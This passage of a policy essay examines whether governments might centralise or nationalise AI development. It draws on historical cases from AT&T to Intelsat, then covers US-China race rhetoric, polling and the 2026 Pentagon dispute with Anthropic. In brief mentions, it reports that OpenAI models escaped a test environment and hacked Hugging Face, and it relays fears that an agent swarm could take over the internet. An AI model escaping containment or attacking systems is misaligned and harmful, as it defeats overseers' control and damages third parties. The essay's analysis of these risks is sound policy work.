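The 1956 settlement left AT&T intact. In return, the company had to stay out of other businesses and license its patents to anyone who paid a reasonable royalty. The letter's influence is hard to judge because, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the telephone regulator had also told the Justice Department that it did not favour a separation.

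The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and the Defense Department again took AT&T's side. The Defense Department's study for the trial claimed that national defence required a regulated monopoly to plan and run the whole network. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), the judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical content, and that nobody in the department had made a serious effort to check it. He still admitted the study as evidence, because the department had held the same opinion since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. But he gave the study less weight than he would have given an independent one.

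Officials can sincerely believe a security argument that also serves a company's interests, especially when only the company has the expertise to test it. Governments could easily end up in the same position with AI if they depend on developers to explain the models those developers build.

In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies, which it regrouped into seven, according to American Heritage. To address the security concern, the settlement required the local companies to provide a single point of contact for defence and emergencies. Evidently the network could be coordinated without a monopoly, although some military planners still worried about how the separated parts would work together in a crisis.

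### Mergers after the Cold War

American weapons makers merged as the arms race was ending. At a 1993 dinner that the industry came to call the "Last Supper", Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told a group of its leaders that the shrinking defence budget could not support all of their companies. He encouraged them to combine and offered to reimburse some of their restructuring costs. According to a Pentagon report cited by Defense One (2022), the number of prime aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to five, and the number of tactical missile suppliers from 13 to three.

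Defence industry consolidation in the 1990s looks larger in counts of companies than in spending data. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) found that the five largest contractors' share of defence contract spending rose from 21.7 per cent in 1990 to 31.3 per cent in 2000, which left more than two thirds with other contractors.

Mullins (2025) argues in *The Myths of the Last Supper* that the industry would have consolidated even without Perry's dinner. Another official had told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. Even during the military build-up of the 1980s, the number of companies supplying key defence sectors fell by about two thirds in five years, as foreign competition destroyed much of their civilian business. Mullins also cites research finding that defence mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely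 than they followed the defence budget.

The timing partly supports the older story. In Carril and Duggan's data, the top five's share was roughly constant for nine years and began to rise rapidly in 1994, just after the dinner. But a wave of mergers was also starting in the rest of the economy. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon may have sped up the process and helped some companies avoid antitrust challenges. Official encouragement probably affected how fast the industry consolidated more than whether it did.

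Carril and Duggan also measured how the mergers affected government purchasing, by comparing markets in which the merging firms had been important with markets in which they had not. They estimated that a merger between two firms with 10 per cent of a market each would have raised the share of spending awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 7 percentage points. It would have raised the share in cost-plus contracts, which repay a company's costs and add a fee, by 5 points.

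Surprisingly, the study found no significant increase in what the government paid. It attributes this to the government often being the only buyer, which allowed it to restrain even a few powerful suppliers. The government would have much less of this power over AI developers, which sell mostly to private customers.

Pentagon officials were slow to see consolidation in the defense industry as a problem. In 2004, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What’s Left of the Defense Industry* quoted them as writing that the industry had not become too consolidated. By 2022 the Pentagon was warning that a lack of competition threatened its supplies.

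### Microchips and many suppliers

Early microchips show that military money can also create competitors. The US government bought every integrated circuit that American firms shipped in 1962, and History of Computer Communications gives its share for the following years:

| Year | Total shipments | Bought by the federal government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
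| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

Government purchases grew almost 29-fold in six years, while private purchases grew from nothing to $197 million. Electronics World (1965) put military sales in 1964 at only about 65 per cent of the total. Part of the difference may be purchases by NASA, which is a federal agency but not part of the military. By either measure, the industry depended heavily on the state at first.

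A historian quoted in FedTech (2018) says the purchasing decisions that mattered most were NASA's choice of integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer and the Air Force's choice of them for the Minuteman II missile. Fairchild was a major supplier to Apollo. Texas Instruments won a Minuteman contract for 22 custom circuits, and Clevite and Westinghouse developed others (Computer History Museum, *1962*).

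The buyers' habits help explain why no monopoly formed. They bought from young firms, and military customers often insisted on a second source, so the inventor of a component had to let a competitor make it too. The AT&T settlement had also opened the patents of Bell Laboratories, where the transistor was invented. Mowery describes both defence research and purchases as important to the early industry, and notes the growth of new firms.

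Companies paid for much of the research themselves. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce of Fairchild estimated that $2 million of initial government spending had led to about $100 million of research and development. He was selling chips to the military, so he had reason to praise its influence, but private firms clearly saw a market worth investing in. By 1965, some circuits that had cost over $100 were selling for a dollar.

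Procurement can spread a technology or concentrate it, depending on the terms. A government would strengthen competition if it bought AI from five developers and required their systems to be interchangeable, but could weaken it by giving a single developer all its classified work.

### Cryptography and the limits of restriction

Software was much harder to control. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and limited most exported products to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, which a computer can try one after another. In 1995 a researcher in France decrypted a message protected by such a key in eight days. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

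The government also proposed the Clipper chip in 1993. It would have encrypted telephone calls, but officials would have kept copies of the keys to use with legal authority. Companies and privacy campaigners opposed it, few customers wanted it, and a researcher soon found a way to bypass the mechanism that gave officials access. Meanwhile, Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program called PGP, which spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case.

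American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online commerce needed strong encryption. Some courts also began to treat source code as protected speech. In January 2000 the government removed most of its restrictions on commercial encryption exports.

Export rules did little to stop the spread of the encryption program PGP, and they would do as little to stop the spread of published model weights. But a programmer could write PGP on an ordinary computer, while a frontier developer needs specialised chips, which governments can control more like nuclear fuel than like software. The history of cryptography is therefore a better guide to restrictions on published models than to restrictions on frontier training.

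### Limits on seizure

The United States took over the telephone and telegraph lines and the main radio stations during the First World War, and returned them in 1919 and 1920. Congress authorised the seizure of the telephones and later ordered their return.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. The companies sued, and less than two months after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power and decided not to.

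Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had the most influence since. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's will. A president who seized an AI company without Congress's authorisation would therefore risk losing in court, even if he claimed there was an emergency.

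The ruling protects companies much less if Congress agrees to the seizure, although the Constitution would still require the government to pay just compensation. The ruling also does little to limit persuasion, which Bullard and Hooper used on GE without seizing anything.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for a single international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities worldwide, from uranium mines to reactors. It would also license and inspect safer work.

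The Baruch Plan was based on an earlier American report, but Baruch added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle inspection later, and it refused to give up the veto.

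Each government asked the other to take the first big risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was building them. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet agreement.

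The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a better order of steps. Stalin was already building a bomb and may never have accepted inspectors on any terms. The United States also weakened its own case by testing two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the negotiations. The plan's failure shows how hard it is for the leading country to propose controls that a distrustful rival that is behind will accept. But with only one attempt, it is impossible to tell which obstacle was decisive.

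### Intelsat

The United States had more success with communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company under federal regulation, to represent the country in a global satellite system. Eleven countries signed the first Intelsat agreements in August 1964, and Intelsat's first satellite went into orbit in April 1965. Some writers now propose Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project.

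Comsat managed the satellite system and began with about 61 per cent of the ownership and votes. Other members accepted this because the United States had the rockets and most of the technology. They also got a system that none of them could easily build alone. Members paid in and shared the income roughly in proportion to their use of the satellites. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 reduced American control, and the American share fell as other countries used the system more.

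Intelsat's founders faced an easier problem than Baruch did. A telephone network is more useful when more countries join it, so the United States gained from letting others in. No country had to give up weapons or admit inspectors to secret sites. The Soviet Union stayed out and started its own system, Intersputnik, but Intelsat was still useful to its members.

American control still caused resentment. When France and Germany needed a rocket for their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, the United States agreed to launch them only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition strengthened the case for Ariane, a European rocket that later took much of the commercial launch market. From the 1980s the United States allowed private satellite systems to compete with Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

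An AGI project would resemble Intelsat if its main product were a service that members wanted to share. If members instead thought it would give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage, they would face a problem closer to that of the Baruch Plan, and having a minority share of the votes would do little to reassure them.

### Invention and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether being first matters as much as most of this history suggests. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained lasting economic power mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, whether or not they invented them. Spreading a technology this way takes decades and depends on training many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant scientists.

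Ding compares three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook the other powers after machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and important kinds of memory chip, and many people expected it to become the leading economic power. But the United States spread computing more widely across its economy, and Japan never overtook it. Chessen and Martell rely on Ding's argument in their case for an Apollo-style programme.

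Someone who favours racing could reply that the atomic bomb changed the balance of power as soon as one country had it, long before nuclear energy spread through any economy. Ding's theory is about economic strength over decades, so it doesn't rule out a sudden military advantage. AI might also spread faster than earlier technologies if it could do much of the engineering needed to put it to use. The evidence for the theory comes from only three industrial revolutions, in which wealth and good schools may have helped countries both to adopt technology and to grow.

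These are good reasons not to treat Ding's pattern as a law. But a government that expects AI's effects to come mainly through the economy should still care at least as much about how many firms can use AI as about which laboratory is a few months ahead.

A technology can also spread widely without many developers. By 1980 more than nine in ten American homes had a telephone, and AT&T served most of them. Until a federal ruling in 1968, AT&T could stop its customers from connecting other companies' equipment to its network, so one company largely decided what people could do with the telephone as it spread.

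## Whether there is a race: documents, lobbying and polls

Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it also bears on whether the United States and China are racing. Two countries can compete to reach AGI first, to use AI most widely or to build better weapons, and a government trying hard at one of these may not be trying at the others. In their official documents, both governments set out adoption and military strength as aims much more clearly than AGI.

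### What the two governments say they want

| Text | Main aim | AGI | Wide adoption | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, July 2017 | Lead the world in AI innovation by 2030 | Not a stated goal | Yes | Yes |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Global dominance in AI | Not a stated goal | Yes | Yes |
| China's "AI Plus" policy, August 2025 | AI throughout the economy and society | Not a stated goal | The main goal | Not one of its six fields |
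| US-China dialogue, autumn 2026 | Fewer accidents and misunderstandings | No | No | Human control, in a spoken agreement only |

In its 2017 plan, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. It also made closer cooperation between military and civilian research one of six main tasks. The "AI Plus" policy is mostly about using AI. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, in fields from science and industry to public services.

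The White House titled its plan *Winning the Race* and compared the contest to the space race. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) criticises the US government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. The criticism applies more to the plan's title than to its contents. In the plan, the winner is whichever country has the largest AI "ecosystem", because it will set the standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Many of the measures, such as faster permits for data centres, would make sense even if the contest had no finish line. The clearest official call for a race to AGI is still the US-China Commission's 2024 recommendation.

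In the autumn of 2026, the US and Chinese governments began to discuss shared dangers while still competing. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes candid exchanges about AI during trade talks that September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. "Super Intelligence" is Washington's new official term for AI in general.

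US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to have the US and China promptly warn each other about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him directly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a vaguer account from China's news agency, in which Xi told Trump that AI should remain under human control. Bessent added that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips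 to China. A channel for warnings is useful even to rivals who expect to keep competing, so the dialogue is evidence that both governments fear accidents, but it is little evidence of whether either has slowed down.

### What China intends

In *China Is Running Multiple AI Races*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese companies mostly compete over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Testifying to a House committee that April, he acknowledged that some of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI, but he thinks policymakers and the industry as a whole have other priorities. The spending he cites supports this view. Alibaba planned to spend more than $50 billion on AI, while one estimate put the AI investment of big American technology companies at about $650 billion for 2026 alone.

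*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the only race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion but warns that China might still feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. This is possible in a trust dilemma, where a false belief about a rival can start a race.

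There is better evidence that China's government wants AI for military and economic competition. Segal describes a decade of "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving technologies such as AI quickly from civilian developers to the armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that its commanders can decide faster than their opponents. China has also advised its leading AI figures not to travel to the United States, for security reasons. This advice suggests that the government wants AI for more than improving its factories, although it might only be meant to protect trade secrets.

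None of this requires a race to AGI. The nearest thing to official support for one came in April 2023, when the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo told officials to take the development of general AI seriously. But the Chinese phrase for "general AI" can also mean general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, and the later "AI Plus" targets all concern the use of AI.

Published plans can't rule out a secret programme. China's small share of the world's compute makes a large one less likely, but a government that badly wanted AGI might have the same share because it couldn't buy the chips. How Chinese officials allocate any extra chips would be more informative. Sending most of a large shipment of Nvidia's H200s to one or two developers for training would suggest a race to the frontier. Spreading the chips among cloud companies and manufacturers would fit Chan's account better.

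Alvin Graylin takes a middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepting that the competition and the risks are real but disputing that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage. This middle position seems to fit the evidence so far best. The United States and China are competing over AI, but only some American officials and companies have clearly made AGI the goal.

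### How companies have used the argument

Ó hÉigeartaigh, the journalist Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth co-author have studied how the American technology industry used the idea of a race with China. The fourth co-author presents the work in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The researchers draw on mostly public material, including advertisements, essays, congressional testimony and government contracts. They trace what companies said about China, what the companies were asking for at the time and, in some cases, what they got.

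American technology executives reacted to China's 2017 AI plan by warning about Chinese competition. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

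Companies also made the argument when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic and Google described a global competition in milder terms. The technology investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft.

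The study shows that companies often used the argument and that some of them did well afterwards, but not that the argument won them the contracts. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI models also improved enormously in those years. Separating the two causes would require comparing companies that talked about China with similar companies that did not. Because the study focuses on prominent executives, the pattern may also look tidier than it would in a random sample of lobbying records.

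Transformer discloses another possible bias. Its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded RAND and a Georgetown University research centre, two of the organisations that the article describes as shaping President Biden's policy on chips.

An argument can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. Drug companies profit from the claim that infections are dangerous, which is true. Business interests in AI also conflict. At an event in 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future", while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, wanted American technology to spread around the world. Both accepted that there was a race, as did Senator Ted Cruz, who used it to argue against regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). The existence of a race therefore doesn't settle which policy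 would help to win it.

Some of the people who make the argument probably believe it. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) accuses Anthropic of supporting chip controls because they hold back its competitors. But Tarun Chhabra had advised the Biden White House on technology before he worked for Anthropic, so his support for the controls didn't begin with the company. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that Anthropic had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which must have cost it some sales. The ban also benefits Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers.

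Both sides have been accused of self-interest. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a report that a group with technology backers paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. AEI, a conservative think tank, reports that accounts it links to Beijing used an AI service to generate posts blaming data centres for high electricity prices. Those posts would be propaganda even if data centres did raise prices.

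A more practical reply to companies that want lighter rules because of China is also that the rules would do little to reduce the US lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under discussion would slow US progress by 1 or 2 per cent, and it puts the US lead in compute at tenfold. On those figures, a 2 per cent loss would leave a lead of 9.8 times. The estimate covers modest rules such as testing and disclosure. A long pause by one country alone would slow that country far more.

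### What developers say binds them

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The signatories said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

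They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI said that companies and countries each have an interest in going as fast as possible, even if humanity as a whole does not. Jain, who works at one of these companies, was describing the same trap that game theorists describe.

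The signatories chose to sign, so they can't be taken to represent all AI workers. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted only the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. That made the statement easy to support. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing, while Meta declined to comment.

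Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a swarm of AI agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

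1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to check that everyone complies.

Some forms of the second step would be legally difficult without government help, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. If the government approved such an agreement, it would centralise decisions about how fast to go, even though the companies would not merge and would keep their own compute and models.

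Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If American companies were eight months ahead, for example, they could spend eight extra months on safety in total. The leader in Armstrong's model faces a similar limit. This limit also explains why Amodei wants both to slow AI down and to tighten chip controls, since a longer lead would allow more caution.

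Altman agreed with the essay and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Only the promise about evaluators is a substantial commitment. President Trump called efforts to make his government slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

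Beijing also criticised the essay. A Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. In an article quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily compared the American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. These outlets have an interest in making chip controls look unfair. But if Chinese officials share this view, the second step could make the third harder.

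Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher at the Shenzhen Institute, said that once people describe AI as a matter of national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A chief executive who describes AI this way to obtain chip controls also gives his own government a reason to take control of his company.

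American critics have concentrated on what Amodei assumes about China. He wrote that a Chinese lead would enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks what kind of lead would have this effect, how large it would have to be and how long it would have to last. Even with a better model, a country needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to produce drones. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would faithfully serve the Chinese state.

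Amodei can partly answer the last point, because he thinks Chinese projects would run these risks too, and would be dangerous whether or not they kept control. The question of how large a lead must be is harder for him, because the answer determines how much time democracies can safely spend, and his plan depends on that time.

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, raises a similar doubt about timing. In May 2026 Anthropic had published two scenarios for 2028, one in which America has a commanding lead and one in which China has caught up. Ding calls it an unfounded assumption that the next two years will decide the competition, and notes that Amodei had published a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025. If the decisive period keeps being pushed back, governments have more time to bargain than the scenarios imply. But the danger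 could still be real even if the predicted date is wrong, and AI has advanced very quickly since 2025.

An overwhelming American lead could also provoke the kind of attack Katzke and Futerman fear. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American projects if it believed AGI was near.

### Polls and forecasts

Americans want to lead in AI and also want to be careful, so the wording of a question has a large effect on the answer, and the same survey can be quoted for or against racing. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group chaired by Eric Schmidt, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant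 fewer rules. But nearly four in five also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, tested two versions of the choice on American voters in June 2024:

| The careful option | The fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A controlled approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful option |
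| Use the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% careful, 23% fast |

Support for caution fell by about 25 points in the second version, where the fast option mentioned China and the careful one no longer promised protection from terrorists. Respondents still preferred caution to speed by more than two to one. Because both options changed, the poll can't show which change mattered more.

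Leaving foreign rivals out of a poll question can also make restraint look more popular than it would be in a real dispute. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an uncontrolled race, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Respondents were not asked what the United States should do if China refused to wait. Opinion may also have changed since the Hugging Face attack, although Quinnipiac's later poll suggests that the public hasn't turned against regulation.

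None of these questions was about public ownership. A person who wants stricter rules may oppose a state takeover, so the answers don't measure support for nationalisation.

Forecasts of nationalisation also rest on little evidence. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, but this was one person's judgement. The expert panel's 34 per cent chance of a government-led project coming first applies only if someone in the United States is first to reach the specified level of AI by 2035. If that condition had a 60 per cent chance of being met, the overall chance would be 0.34 × 0.6, or about 20 per cent. The chance of full nationalisation would be lower, because a government could also lead a project through contracts with private companies.

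## How the United States has used security powers over AI developers

The US government gave AI developers more orders in 2026 than before, but it did not nationalise any of them. It threatened to make Anthropic supply the armed forces on the government's terms, then tried to exclude the company from military work. In June it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. It also reportedly asked OpenAI to release a new model in stages.

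These measures differ greatly in their legal force:

| Measure in 2026 | What it centralises | Legal basis | Main limit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to compel supply, February | Decisions about military use | Defense Production Act | The Pentagon never carried it out | Military need |
| Supply-chain risk designations, March | Decisions about military use | Two procurement laws | They cover only certain military systems | Risk to operations, mixed with political attacks |
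| Review before release, June | Early knowledge of new models | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, and 30 days at most | Cyber risk and national security |
| Export order, June | Decisions about who may use a model | Export-control powers | It covers only foreign nationals | Cyber risk |
| Request for a staged release, June | Early access to a model | A request needs none | The company can refuse | Security concerns |
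| White House Accord, September | Little so far | None | Nobody can enforce it | Better controls inside companies |

Rivalry with China was a small part of the reasons officials gave for these measures. The administration presented its review of new models partly as a way to preserve American leadership. The other measures were mostly about cyberattacks or who decides how the military uses the AI it buys.

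### The contract and the two refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The two signed a two-year contract in July 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the dispute that followed.

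The military version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. For example, the Pentagon could use it to analyse foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

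In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions on Claude's use with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

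On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon had already disagreed with one supplier over permitted uses, and the order extended its terms to all suppliers.

The government's case is that elected leaders and the law, not companies, should decide how the armed forces operate. If five suppliers each had their own forbidden uses, commanders would have to remember five sets of rules. An officer under attack could also hardly wait for a company to grant an exception. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get one.

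Anthropic replied that it had never tried to veto particular operations and was only declining to sell Claude for two purposes. A contract that permits all lawful uses prevents only what the law already forbids, which is the problem Amodei saw with surveillance. Congress could settle both questions by legislating on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic would need to rely on a contract.

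### The threat to compel Anthropic

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without the restrictions.

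Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so an order under it would have had a firmer legal basis than Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, but it may not let the government rewrite a supplier's terms. Commerce Department rules under the Act generally allow a supplier to refuse an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or wants a product the supplier doesn't offer.

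Anthropic could have made both arguments, since it had never sold an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model under a different contract, so Anthropic would not have to build anything new. No court has considered these arguments, because Hegseth chose to designate the company instead.

Compulsion would have centralised decisions much more than exclusion does, because the company could not have walked away. A company that loses a contract can still sell to everyone else. The two threats were also hard to reconcile. Lin thought that a company essential to national security could not easily also be a danger to it. There could be exceptions, such as the only manufacturer of an unreliable aircraft part, but Hegseth had just told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

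The Pentagon had much of its bargaining power because several companies offered models of similar quality. Officials could therefore threaten to drop Claude, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. If only one company had a good enough model, excluding it would hurt the armed forces too, and officials would find it more attractive to compel the company to cooperate. More concentration among developers could therefore lead to stronger state control, even if officials did not object to concentration itself.

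### From a social media post to two designations

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with it.

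This last order could have threatened Anthropic's survival as a frontier developer. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also has a Pentagon contract, so under a literal reading Google would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the order, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

Hegseth's formal designations, made under two different laws, were much narrower. They excluded Anthropic's products from certain sensitive military systems. The Justice Department said in court that the designation under the first law, section 3252, would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that it would not even stop them from using Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

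The announcement evidently had effects far beyond its legal reach. Before customers had these explanations, more than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It made this estimate for its own lawsuit, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted it.

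### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one under each law. It challenged the section 3252 designation before Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation.

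The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Disputed wording | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Procedural errors | Serious | Harmless |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
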